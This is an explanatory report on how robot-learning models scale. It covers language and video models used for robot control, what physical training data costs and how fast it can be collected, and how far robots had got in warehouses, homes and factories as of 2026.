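Asynchronous execution removes the pauses between chunks by having the policy compute the next chunk while the motor controller executes the current one, as in ScaleVLA's DexJoCo tests. This keeps the movement smooth, but the policy still acts on old images. Old images are sometimes harmless, since Lazzati and colleagues found that policies acting on observations several steps old could match chunked ones on simulated Libero tasks. They are a bigger problem when a plug slips sideways, because the queued commands still direct the robot to the plug's old position.

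Even so, the policy with the longest delay was the fastest at the charger task. Its successful trials took a median of 114 seconds, compared with 147 for the smallest backbone. It lost a fraction of a second on each chunk but saved much more time by making fewer failed attempts at the socket. For slow, precise work in a scene that doesn't change while the robot computes, a better model can be worth the delay.

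### General models in direct control

ScaleVLA still trains an action network for each benchmark. A more radical approach is to connect a language model to a robot and have it choose the commands. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of twelve general models from several companies, none of which had robotics training. In some tests, the models set the motor commands directly. In others, they wrote a control program, trained a new controller by trial and error, or supervised an existing policy.

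On simulated kitchen tasks from Libero, the models received camera images and output each movement of a seven-joint robot arm. The best, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 5.5% of attempts, and several models never succeeded. Newer models were better at reaching and grasping objects but usually failed later in the task.

When the researchers gave Mythos Preview a cursor that it could place on the camera image to read off an object's identity and distance, its success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6% to 32%. Depth maps made little difference. Apparently, the model could interpret the scene but could not estimate positions accurately enough to act on it.

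Several models could write a program that kept a simulated four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, about as long as the test lasted. Setting the motors directly was much harder. When a pretrained walking controller controlled the legs, the models could steer the robot through simple navigation tasks, and Mythos Preview averaged 54 out of 100 across eleven of them.

The researchers also tested the models on a real quadruped. Models could find and approach a marked table about eight metres away, though many stopped too early. One, Grok 4.1 Fast, headed for the table's reflection in a glass door. No model completed a loop of the office corridors, mainly because the models lost track of the robot's position.

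No model got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor by any method, but newer models kept it balanced for longer when it started upright.

For legged robots, these results exclude the effect of delay, because the researchers paused the simulation while each model chose its next command. In real time, a legged robot would need about 83 commands a second, but the models could supply only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. The researchers did not pause the simulation for the arm, which cannot fall over.

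Across all the tests except high-level navigation, the combined score rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Mythos Preview. Progress in general models therefore carries over to robots, although the gains were most consistent where another controller handled the joints. *CaP-Bench*, a benchmark of more than 100 manipulation tasks, also found that the best general models can write working robot programs without training on the tasks.

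### GPT-6 Astra

Two months after Anthropic's tests, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which controls robot arms much better. The robotics company Galbot, whose researchers also worked on ScaleVLA, tested it in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). Astra either chose the arm's movements alone or corrected those proposed by π0.5 where necessary. All three sets of tasks in the table were simulated.

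| Tasks | Astra alone | Astra with π0.5 | π0.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboLab: ten tasks, mostly picking and placing with one arm | 98% | 92% | 36% |
| RoboDojo: ten harder tasks with two arms | 26% | 48% | 16% |
| Ten tasks with robot hands (score out of 100) | 17 | 62 | 44 |

The 98% is 49 successes in 50 attempts, with no demonstrations of the test tasks. It far exceeds the best arm result in Anthropic's tests, though the tasks and software differed. On harder tasks, Astra's plan was often right, but it could not carry it out. In RoboDojo, it scored 100 for sorting objects into categories, 36 for putting bottles in a bin and zero for a Mahjong tile-handling task.

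Astra worked best there as a supervisor. In the combined RoboDojo runs, π0.5 produced 86% of the control steps and Astra produced the rest. In Anthropic's study, by contrast, the supervising models lowered the policy's success rate on standard Libero tasks. Both results make sense if a supervisor helps most when the policy is weak. The policy in Anthropic's study was already good at those tasks, whereas Galbot chose most of its RoboDojo tasks from those where π0.5 did worst. On three new tasks that Anthropic's policy could not do at all, the strongest models added some successes.

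Controlling legs remained difficult. A simulated humanoid directed by Astra failed to reach the goal in five successive attempts at one obstacle course. A 30-second run took 250 calls to the model, averaging 39.86 seconds each, or nearly three hours of computing. At 100 commands a second, a robot would need almost 4,000 commands during one such call, compared with 22 for ScaleVLA.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) similarly concludes that Astra, with well-designed software around the model and enough computing time, came close to the maximum score on many isolated benchmarks. Long tasks, recovery from failure, transfer between tasks, and the time and cost of each run remained problems. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) cautions that the first studies of Astra give only a partial account of its abilities because each covered particular benchmarks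 or settings.

It is also unclear how much of Astra's skill at controlling robots came from training that was not aimed at robotics. Yu and colleagues attribute the skill mainly to broad pretraining. Vedder instead credits first-person human video and teleoperation data, and writes that Astra was the first publicly released vision-language model pretrained on such data. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes gains in computer use, coding, science and other office work but does not discuss robot data. If Vedder is right, Astra is partly evidence for scaling physical data inside a very large model, and Anthropic's weaker results better indicate how much language-model training alone helps with robot control.

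### Starting from a video model

Developers can also start from a video model that someone else may already have spent the compute to train. Unlike a still image of a cup, a video can show what happens when a hand pushes it. A model trained to predict video has to learn some of this, and developers can then train it to output a robot's actions as well.

Generating video is slow, so some designs skip it when the robot is running. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes a policy built on a five-billion-parameter video model with an added action expert. During training, the policy learns to predict both future video and actions. When controlling the robot, it can skip the video and generate only a short sequence of actions, so the robot benefits from the video training without the delay.

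Runway's *Praxis-1* describes a robot model that the video company built on its existing video pretraining and released with open weights. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics* that Praxis-1 succeeded in 46.2% of 1,200 attempts on a 120-task version of RoboLab, ahead of open rivals such as Nvidia's Cosmos 3 Nano. After 30 minutes of examples from a warehouse, a humanoid running Praxis-1 cleared a pile of planks in six of ten attempts. Thirty minutes is very little data for a new job, but a 60% success rate is too low for most warehouses. Runway's partners also adapted the model to an industrial arm and a two-armed packing station.

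The start-up Rhoda AI has made the largest bet on web video. According to Robotics 24/7's *Rhoda AI exits stealth mode with $450M Series A*, the company's model predicts the next stretch of video, converts the prediction into actions, carries them out and looks again, repeating the cycle every few hundred milliseconds. Rhoda says a new task often needs as little as 10 hours of teleoperation. RoboPapers' *Causal Video Models Are Data-Efficient Robot Policy Learners* puts the figure at 20 hours for complex, multi-step tasks and reports that the base model trained on hundreds of years of video.

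Two hundred years of video would be about 1.75 million hours, over three times the physical data behind GEN-1. That comparison overstates the value of web video, because most of it shows nothing a robot needs to do and none of it records motor commands, which come from the 10 or 20 hours of robot data. To measure what the video contributes, Rhoda would have to hold the robot data fixed and vary the compute used to train on video. If success on many tasks then rose predictably with that compute, video pretraining would come closer to the language-model pattern than anything in ScaleVLA. A rise on a single task would be much weaker evidence, since it could depend on how often similar movements appear in the videos.

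### Generating the training data

Developers can also use a video model to make robot data. They give it a picture of the robot and an instruction, and it generates a video of the robot doing the task. The video has no joint angles, so a second network, called an inverse dynamics model, infers from the frames which actions would have produced the movement. They then train the policy on the video and the inferred actions as if a person had recorded them. *GR00T N1* used this method for both generated videos and videos of people.

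Peike Li recounts that DreamGen, a 2025 project led by Nvidia researchers, started from one teleoperated pick-and-place task and used a video model to generate examples with other objects, actions and rooms. After training on these examples, a humanoid could perform 22 behaviours that nobody had demonstrated to it. The method expanded the original data more than 300-fold, and success rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of generated examples.

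Li calls this the first way of scaling robot data that is not limited by human time. That is true of the number of examples, but the video model still limits what they contain. If it generates wet cloth folding incorrectly, a million more videos will repeat the mistake, and the inverse dynamics model adds its own errors. The method probably works best for adding variety, such as new rooms and objects, which was more valuable in earlier experiments than extra hours of data from the same place.

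A physics simulator offers more control over contact and movement because engineers write its rules explicitly. Vedder expects the decisive method to be "Real to (Traditional) Sim to Real", which means building a simulated copy of a real situation, letting the policy practise there, and then returning the policy to the robot. By "traditional" he means a conventional simulator rather than a generated video.

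Vedder bases his argument on the history of chatbots. Models that only imitated text learned to give confident wrong answers, because a plausible guess was usually closer to the training text than an admission of doubt. They also treated their own earlier mistakes as evidence. Reinforcement learning reduced both faults by scoring whether the final answer was right, and he says most training compute for language models now goes into it. Correcting a robot by hand on every new task would take too many people, but a simulated robot can drop a plate thousands of times using only compute.

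Developers could therefore spend their spare compute on simulation. OpenAI's Rubik's cube hand showed in 2019 that trial and error in simulation can work for one difficult task. Extending this method to thousands of household tasks requires simulated cloth, food and cables that behave like real ones, plus a way to score each attempt. Even friction is hard to model, so robots that handle delicate objects usually still need real-world data.

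### Could frontier models bypass the robot scaling curves?

In an August 2026 essay, *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress*, Amelia Michael argues that robot laboratories use small vision-language models mainly to identify objects and interpret instructions. Small models already do this well enough, so new frontier models have had little effect on robots. A sufficiently capable frontier model, however, might control robots itself or delegate the fast movements to smaller policies. It might also build much better simulators, extract actions from existing video, or invent a new training method. Any of these could bypass the slow collection of robot data, so a forecast based on robot scaling curves might be far too pessimistic.

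Michael cautions that advanced robots may need physical data that no frontier model can infer, and notes that coding agents had not yet dramatically sped up robotics despite their success in neighbouring fields. She adds that ordinary scaling of robot models might succeed first and make the bypass irrelevant.

ScaleVLA appeared three months later and contradicts one of her premises. Changing only the backbone and the width of its connection to the action head improved results on every benchmark. On the real robot, the gain came in lining up a plug, which requires little language. Small vision-language models were therefore still limiting some policies. Adopting larger backbones, which requires no new robot data, may help close the compute gap between robot models and frontier models.

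The experiment gives weaker support to the idea that pretrained backbones can bypass the need for robot data. ScaleVLA's policies still learned from demonstrations, though on Libero the largest backbone reduced the number needed by a factor of between two and five. On RoboCasa, its lead over the best smaller backbone grew from about five points to nine when the demonstrations per task increased from 30 to 100, which suggests that large backbones and robot data complement each other.

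Astra's 98% on RoboLab is closer to what Michael described, since Astra needed no demonstrations of the tasks. Astra is slow, but even a model that takes 40 seconds to choose a movement could complete tasks in a paused simulator, and developers could then train a small, fast policy on the recordings. Berman and colleagues suggest that even models that rarely succeed may be useful for generating robot training data. Language models could also train robot controllers through reinforcement learning. In Anthropic's tests, GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview could each train a competent controller for a simulated robot in four hours.

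Researchers who fit robot scaling curves today keep the backbone fixed, usually at a few billion parameters. If backbones improve every year, those curves will underestimate progress even when their exponents are right. ScaleVLA suggests that the correction for one very large backbone upgrade is equivalent to having a few times as much data. The correction would be much larger if policies trained on Astra's recordings worked on real robots without further demonstrations.

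## How fast physical data can be collected

Better backbones may reduce the number of demonstrations a policy needs, but people still have to record them. Language-model developers found their text already on the web. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, a thousand times what GPT-3 trained on. Robot developers have no such public stock and mostly pay for their data by the hour. The third of the four conditions is that they can keep multiplying this data, which depends on what an hour costs, how fast people can record, and how much a robot learns from the recordings.

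### Four ways to record a task

Teleoperation data most closely matches what the robot will do, because the robot itself makes every movement. According to Potter, though, every recording needs a robot as well as a person, the operator often can't feel the object, and only a fraction of the recordings are useful for training. The work can also be very repetitive. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes an operator who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee.

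Handheld grippers let people record demonstrations without a robot. *Universal Manipulation Interface* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the design that gave UMI data its name, a portable gripper that people can take into any home or workplace. AgileX, which sells such grippers, reports in *What Is UMI?* a speed of 111 demonstrations an hour for arranging a cup, over three times as fast as teleoperation, which implies at most 37 an hour by teleoperation. However, because people record without a robot arm, they can easily make movements that a particular arm cannot.

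Wearable devices record the fingers too. For part of its *EgoScale* study, NVIDIA put trackers on people's wrists, motion-capture gloves on their hands, and cameras on their heads and wrists. A headset is a simpler way to record hand movements. *EgoDex* (2025) contains 829 hours of headset recordings with tracked hand positions, divided into 338,000 demonstrations of 194 tabletop tasks. The average demonstration lasts under nine seconds.

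People can record first-person video with only a camera while doing work they would do anyway. Software then has to estimate where their wrists and fingers were, which is difficult when an object hides them.

| Method | Speed | What it usually fails to record |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | up to 37 cup demonstrations an hour | touch, and people's natural speed |
| Handheld gripper | 111 cup demonstrations an hour | the robot's arm and body, separate fingers, touch |
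| Gloves and trackers | close to natural speed | the robot's body, how hard the fingers press |
| First-person video | natural speed | the robot's body, force, touch, exact hand positions |

### What an hour costs

Potter thinks expense is probably teleoperation's biggest drawback. For a simple arm, most of that expense is now the operator's pay. *Building a robotics research setup that lives next to my desk* (Plappert, 2026) describes an industrial-grade arm, two cameras and teleoperation equipment that together cost less than €5,000, excluding tax and computing, roughly a tenth of what a comparable set-up cost at OpenAI around 2019. Spread over 2,000 hours of use, the new equipment costs less than €2.50 an hour. Employbl, a job board, lists pay from $30 an hour for people who collect data at Figure, a humanoid-robot company.

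At $30 an hour, each cup demonstration costs about 27 cents in wages with a handheld gripper and at least 81 cents with teleoperation. The gripper therefore saves money mainly by making the worker faster.

Video costs more to prepare than to film. *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (EconoTimes, 2026) quotes an unnamed industry expert who estimates that filming costs about 100 yuan ($14) an hour and preparation costs 500 to 700 yuan ($70 to $100). This is only one estimate, but the ratio is plausible because someone has to check the footage, recover the hand movements and describe each action. Suppliers may also struggle to resell footage because it is often made to one customer's requirements, whereas any language model developer could reuse a web page.

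The market has grown despite these costs. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that the start-up Memories.ai has launched a platform for gig workers to film physical tasks, and that the company says its customers include three frontier AI laboratories.

### Figure's billion-dollar plan

Figure has the most ambitious collection plan so far. In August 2026, it announced Index, an app that pays people to film themselves doing chores and other work. Figure's *Introducing Index* says the company had paid contributors $15 million and would spend over $1 billion on data and compute in the next twelve months. Figure does not say how it will divide the money between the two, though news reports often describe all of it as payment for filmed chores.

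At launch, the app was receiving 30 minutes of video every second:

30 minutes × 86,400 seconds a day = 43,200 hours a day, or about 302,000 hours a week

Figure's uploads arrived at about 300,000 hours a week, 30 times as fast as Generalist was collecting data in late 2025. A week of them would exceed GEN-0's whole dataset. Figure had 44,000 weekly users, so they uploaded an average of about seven hours each, which is believable.

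The payments also suggest that an hour of video can cost little. If contributors had uploaded at the launch rate for all four months before the announcement, they would have supplied about 5.3 million hours, at just under $3 each. The rate presumably started much lower, so the true cost per hour is higher. If the 16 million videos averaged five minutes each, the total would be 1.3 million hours, at about $11 each.

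Figure says it is on a path to increase Index a hundredfold. If that means a hundred times as much video, paying contributors even $3 an hour would cost about $4.5 billion a year. The announced budget could fund collection at that rate only briefly, unless Figure pays contributors much less.

Uploaded hours also overstate usable hours. Figure filters the videos, checks for fraud, discards near-duplicate segments, rebalances the tasks and writes captions, but it does not say how much footage remains. Discarding near-duplicates makes sense given the evidence that variety matters more than volume. Figure counts 116 environments and 373 tasks per thousand hours. The larger part of *EgoScale*'s video averages about 490 scenes and 300 tasks per thousand hours, though the two projects may count environments differently.

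### What rose from 9% to 56%

Three weeks after announcing Index, Figure reported that pretraining on its data had raised a robot's success rate at household chores from 9% to 56%. As 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) points out, data collection had begun in May under another name, so the result comes from several months of recordings, most of them made before Figure announced the billion-dollar plan. *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026) instead presents it as the result of the first month of spending.

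The percentages compare two models, not the same robot before and after a month of learning. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, both models had the same design and task-specific data. One started from random parameters, and the other, Helix 2.5, was first pretrained on Index. Figure tested both in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area where it had collected no data.

Figure calls the test "zero-shot", but the robot had trained on all three chores elsewhere. Only the homes and the objects were new. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) gives the results for each chore:

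| Chore | Successes in 140 trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | 94 | 67% |
| Folding four towels and putting them in a basket | 87 | 62% |
| Putting away 13 to 15 toys | 56 | 40% |
| All three | 237 of 420 | 56% |

A trial failed if the robot left even one toy on the floor, needed a safety intervention or ran over the time limit. If the robot had the same, independent chance of success with each item, a 40% success rate with 14 toys would mean about 94% per toy, and the towel result would mean about 89% per towel.

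The experiment is good evidence that human video can help a humanoid in unfamiliar homes. The gap is far too large to be chance, and 爱范儿 reports that the evaluation was blind. The experiment is weaker evidence that Index is better than other ways of pretraining a robot, because the 9% model was trained from scratch, while most developers start from a vision-language model, as Figure did for its previous policy, Helix 02. Figure reports that Helix 2.5 used half as much task-specific data as a Helix 02 policy and matched its performance, even though the older policy had trained on recordings from the place where Figure tested it. This is encouraging, but Figure changed more than the pretraining data between the two policies.

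No test chore made up more than 1.90% of the Index pretraining data. Figure has not published how many hours of data it used, but if the total were a million, 1.90% would be 19,000 hours of one chore, over ten times the Toyota Research Institute's entire pretraining dataset.

Figure also trained models on one, two, four and eight equal shares of the data. It used the three smaller runs to predict the action error of the largest, and was off by only 0.54% of the total change in error. This is progress on the first condition, since Generalist has not published such a check for GEN-1. But the prediction extended only one doubling beyond the data used to make it, and many different curves would give similar predictions over that range. It also covered action error rather than success at chores, and Figure reports success rates only with all of the pretraining data and with none. Testing the intermediate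 models in the same 30 homes would show whether success rates improve as predictably as action error.

Two competitors questioned the value of a 56% success rate. Tony Zhao, who runs Sunday Robotics, argued that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation. His company's robot had folded 778 of 785 garments, although each trial involved only one garment. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing a rival humanoid, said the results proved that imitation learning does not generalise. His claim goes too far, because pretraining raised success sixfold in homes the robot had never entered. Zhao's objection is stronger, because a household would not want to check the work of a robot that fails to make almost half the beds.

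### NVIDIA's test of human video

NVIDIA's *EgoScale* study, published in February 2026, used much less video but tested the robot at more than one data size. Its robot had two hands with 22 joints each, about as many as a human hand. Before pretraining, the researchers used software to estimate the positions of 21 points on each hand in the videos, then converted them into joint angles for the robot hand. This let the policy learn from video of people in much the same way as from a teleoperated robot.

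After pretraining the policy on each of the five amounts of video, the researchers trained it on robot demonstrations of five tasks: rolling up a shirt, separating one card from a deck, picking up fruit with tongs, unscrewing bottle caps and transferring liquid with a syringe. They used 20 demonstrations for the shirt task and 100 for each of the others. The average completion score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000.

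This score gives partial credit. A robot that grasps a bottle and turns the cap three times gets 0.6, even if the cap stays on, so a score of 0.71 does not mean the robot completed 71% of its attempts. The rise still matters because it shows improvement in finger movements, which cannot be tested with grippers.

The study's formula for the prediction error is:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

The paper's definition of D as hours of video must be wrong, because the formula would then reach zero at about 3,000 hours and be negative at 20,000, and a squared error can't be negative. Rounding in the two constants is too small to explain this. If D means thousands of hours, the error falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000, which is plausible. The formula would still reach zero at about three million hours. Figure's app could receive that much video in ten weeks, so developers may soon find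 out where the error stops following the formula.

*Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, raises the question of how much of the gain depends on using such a human-like hand. *EgoScale* partly answers it with a test on a different robot with three-fingered hands. Human pretraining improved success on both of that robot's tasks by over 30 percentage points, but the training also included some recordings from the robot itself.

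Human video did not replace robot data in these experiments. The best version of NVIDIA's policy had an extra training stage, which used about 50 hours of recordings from people wearing gloves and trackers and four hours from the robot in matching scenes. After this stage, the policy learned to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, succeeding in 88% of attempts. It failed without either the large video dataset or the extra stage. Xiaomi used a larger share of robot data, adding over 7,200 hours of its own to 100,000 hours from handheld grippers.

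Another study makes longer training a less likely explanation for the benefit. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) reports that success on four real tasks, with 20 trials per task, rose with every increase in human video from zero to 7,831 hours. The robot data and the number of training steps stayed fixed.

### How long a tenfold increase takes

Generalist said in its GEN-0 announcement that robotics was "no longer limited by data". At the 10,000 hours a week it reported then, growing its 270,000 hours of data tenfold would take about 4.7 years. The hundredfold increase needed to match the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would take 51 years, so the collection rate has to keep growing. Generalist said its collection was accelerating, but going from 270,000 hours to half a million in five months requires only about 10,600 hours a week. The true rate may be higher, because the company says it has more than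 half a million hours.

The table compares three rates. The first two start from Generalist's 270,000 hours, and the third counts Figure's unfiltered uploads from zero.

| Target | 10,000 hours a week | 10,000 a week, doubling every year | Figure's launch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 million hours | 4.7 years | 2.1 years | 9 weeks |
| 27 million hours | 51 years | 5.2 years | 1.7 years |
| 877 million hours (100,000 years) | 1,700 years | 10 years | 56 years |

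A company that relies on handheld grippers needs years of rapid growth to expand its data a hundredfold, while one that relies on video might do it in two years if most of the footage is usable. Simulation can be even faster for some skills. Understanding AI reports that Figure generated years of simulated walking in a few hours.

### Goldberg's 100,000-year gap

The last row of the table comes from *Good Old-Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000-Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), by Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley. He argues that robots have far less data than language models. He measures text by how long a person would need to read it, which is about 100,000 years for the text used to train a large language model.

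The figure is easy to reproduce. Suppose a model trains on 15 trillion tokens, each token is three quarters of a word, and a person reads 240 words a minute without ever stopping:

15 trillion × 0.75 / 240 = 47 billion minutes, or about 89,000 years

Today's largest models train on tens of trillions of tokens, so the number would be even higher for them. GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would take only about 1,800 years, or 16 million hours, to read. At its launch rate, Figure's app would receive that many hours of data in a year. The gap is therefore about one fiftieth as large for a robot equivalent of GPT-3.

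More importantly, reading time is an arbitrary way to compare text with robot data. A person reads about 19,000 tokens an hour, but a robot generates and observes far more. The table converts the same 15 trillion tokens at two other rates: 53 tokens a second, the number of FAST tokens that describe a second of two-armed T-shirt folding, and 1,000 tokens a second, which assumes one 1,000-token sample of images and text each second.

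| What counts as an hour of data | Tokens per hour | Time equal to 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A person reading | 19,200 | 89,000 years |
| Compressed robot actions | 191,000 | 9,000 years |
| Camera images and instructions | 3.6 million | 475 years |

The result changes by a factor of nearly 200 depending on the unit, and none of these units measures how much a model learns. Most camera images are almost identical to the one before, so the last row is probably far too optimistic. But a robot may learn more from an hour in a new kitchen than a language model learns from an hour of reading. Only scaling experiments can show how the kinds of data compare, by measuring how many hours of each are needed to reduce failures by the same amount.

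Goldberg's number is therefore a useful warning about scale, but not a forecast. It also applies only to robots meant to do almost anything. By contrast, UMIACS, a computing institute at the University of Maryland, reports a system that averaged 92.5% success on four tasks after 30 minutes of human demonstrations per task.

Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots useful now, then collecting data while they work. Working robots would record their own commands and mistakes, which human video lacks. 极客公园 reports that Figure says it has built over 350 of its latest humanoids. If 350 robots each worked 16 hours a day, they would record about 39,000 hours of data a week, nearly four times Generalist's 2025 rate. They would have to be reliable enough for customers to keep them running that long.

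### Does dexterity need touch?

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, thinks developers are collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he says a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with around 1,000 in each fingertip. He describes an experiment in which a person lights a match, then tries again with numbed fingertips. The second attempt takes about four times as long, even though the person can see just as well and already knows how to light a match. A video of the first attempt would show the fingers moving but not the sensations that guided them.

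Brooks also disputes the comparison with earlier successes in AI. Speech and image recognition systems learned from enormous datasets, but engineers had already spent decades working out how to capture sound and images in a useful form. Engineers have no comparable tradition for touch. More video will not help if it lacks the information the task requires.

*EgoScale* is the best available reply. Its policy received camera images, an instruction and the robot's joint positions, but no touch signal, and it still improved at separating cards and using a syringe. Vision can replace some touch, because a wrist camera can show a card bending or a bottle cap turning. Joint positions also carry some information about force, because a finger that stops short of its commanded position is being blocked by something.

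Teleoperation is another argument against the strongest version of Brooks's claim. If an operator can complete a task using the robot's cameras without feeling anything, then touch is not essential for that task. In human video, however, the person filmed did feel the object, and may have tightened their grip for a reason no camera recorded. Zeng and colleagues found the same problem with demonstrators who act on information the policy doesn't receive. A larger dataset would contain more of these unexplained movements.

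Figure's own robots suggest a compromise in which a company pretrains on cheap video and adds touch later, using a smaller amount of robot data. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* says that touch feeds directly into the model alongside vision. *Scaling Helix* describes an earlier package-handling system in which the company added force sensing as a substitute for touch and reported more precise grips.

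Brooks's argument is most convincing for fast or delicate work in which the fingers hide the object, and least convincing for folding towels. Developers could test it by training two policies for the same robot hand, one with fingertip sensor readings and one without, and repeating the comparison with different amounts of human video. If the performance gap shrank as the amount of video grew, more video would be compensating for the lack of touch data. If the gap stayed the same, companies would have to start paying for touch recordings, which almost nobody collects today.

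## What robots could do outside the laboratory in 2026

Customers will judge a robot by how often it works on their own premises. Rivière and Denain reviewed the evidence on this for Epoch AI in February 2026, assessing the best robot of any shape for each of 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation. They left out robots that follow a fixed script or are controlled by a remote operator, which excludes most industrial robots in use today.

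The review gives each task one of five grades.

| Grade | Meaning | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | 2 |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills, under severe constraints | 5 |
| Validated in lab | Robots have most of the skills and are reasonably reliable in controlled settings | 3 |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do the task in the real world, in a limited area or role | 2 |
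| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially, with proven value and acceptable safety and quality | 2 |

Three of the four tasks in the top two grades are navigation tasks: delivering food, carrying a person through a building and inspecting things underwater. Navigation tolerates larger errors than manipulation. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Of the 11 tasks that involve handling objects, only warehouse picking received a deployment grade. The table shows the February ratings for five of the 11.

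| Task | Grade | Evidence on success | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking warehouse items of varying weight and fragility | Production deployment | over 99%, possibly 99.9%, according to interviews with roboticists | close to a person's, or faster |
| Sorting parcels on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | over 95% in a one-hour demonstration | about 4 times slower |
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans | about 5 times slower on towels, at least 10 times on jeans |
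| Connecting cables inside a PC | Significant limits in lab | 100% with four rigid connectors, but no attempt at the full task | 27 seconds per connector |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research stage | a robot positioned planks while a person drove the screws | no figure |

### Warehouses and parcel centres

Picking gets the top grade because of two specialised machines. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, handles items as different as books and bags of sweets, but it works in an area closed to people. Rivière and Denain judge that it can do the task as they define it. Boston Dynamics' Stretch handles only heavy cardboard boxes, which it unloads from containers after an employee has brought it to the right place.

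Stretch's record has grown since the review. The fleet now handles about 800,000 cases a week, according to *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026). Amazon has had a failure as well as a success. In October 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) described Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated arms. Four months later, Amazon added a note that it no longer uses Blue Jay in its operations but is keeping the underlying technology.

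Parcel sorting has changed most. Epoch's rating relied on a one-hour demonstration by Figure. In May 2026, Figure streamed three humanoids turning packages barcode-down on a conveyor. Noqta's *Figure AI's F.03 Humanoids Cross 200 Hours of Nonstop Package Sorting* (2026) gives the company's count as about 249,560 packages in 200 hours, or one every 2.9 seconds. In a ten-hour contest Figure held between a robot and an intern, the intern won by 12,924 packages to 12,732, according to ProPakistani's *Human intern beats humanoid robot at its own game* (2026), so the speed gap on this one task has almost closed.

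The robots' accuracy is less clear. In TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, describes the first 24 hours as free of failures. Outside experts saw pauses and occasional errors, according to a summary of Business Insider's reporting by goargulaainews.web.app (2026). Adcock apparently meant that the line never stopped, which is a lower standard than handling every package correctly. The robots were also working at Figure's own headquarters.

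Conventional sorting machines set a demanding benchmark. In *AI守住快递分拣的"最后一米"*, 张 (2026) puts the error rate of automated sorting in China at 3 to 5 parcels in every 10,000. At that rate, Figure's robots would have mishandled 75 to 125 packages in 200 hours, compared with about 12,500 at the 5% error rate of the earlier demonstration. The two jobs aren't identical, but a parcel company would want to know which figure is closer to the robots' actual number of errors.

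China Post has since put robots to work in a real sorting centre. Xinhua's *China's AI Robots Sort Up to 1,200 Parcels an Hour* (2026) describes robots in Guangzhou that load packages and identify irregular items. This is enough to move the task up to a pilot deployment, but the robots still handle only a small share of the 6.5 million items the centre processes each day. If each robot sorted 1,200 items an hour for 20 hours a day, the centre would need about 270 of them to handle everything.

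Humanoids have done much less commercial work than Stretch. Agility Robotics' Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes (storage bins) at a GXO warehouse in Georgia, according to EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026). The Stretch fleet handles more cases than that in a day. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Agility earned $174,362 and sold no robots, and that it had three robots at its flagship customer.

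The number of humanoids shipped is a poor guide to how many do useful work. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites a Counterpoint Research count of 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026, with most of the growth coming from theme parks, shops and public venues. Alex Zhou, the founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that about 20,000 humanoids were installed in 2025 but only a few thousand are doing real work, according to Nexithon Technologies. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that GXO may take up to 1,000 of Apptronik's humanoids over four years, but only if trials succeed.

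### Laundry, cables and furniture

Dyna Robotics' robots have already folded over 200,000 towels for ten paying commercial clients in three months, and 99% of the towels passed the quality check. Rivière and Denain still did not give laundry folding a deployment grade, because identical towels are much easier to fold than a household's mixture of shirts, trousers and sheets.

Figure's robot completed the towel chore in 62% of trials in unfamiliar homes. In Figure's video, the robot spent more than five minutes on four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). This is progress on working in new places, but it doesn't justify raising the grade for laundry as a whole.

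The rating of cable insertion depends heavily on how the task is defined. The battery maker CATL says its humanoids insert connectors into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability, even though the attached cables bend and sag. Epoch's task is to connect at least three types of cable inside a cramped PC case so that the computer starts. The robot cannot see well there, and its arm may not fit. In November, ScaleVLA's largest model plugged a phone charger into a power strip on a table in nine of ten trials near the usual position, but the strip was also easy to reach.

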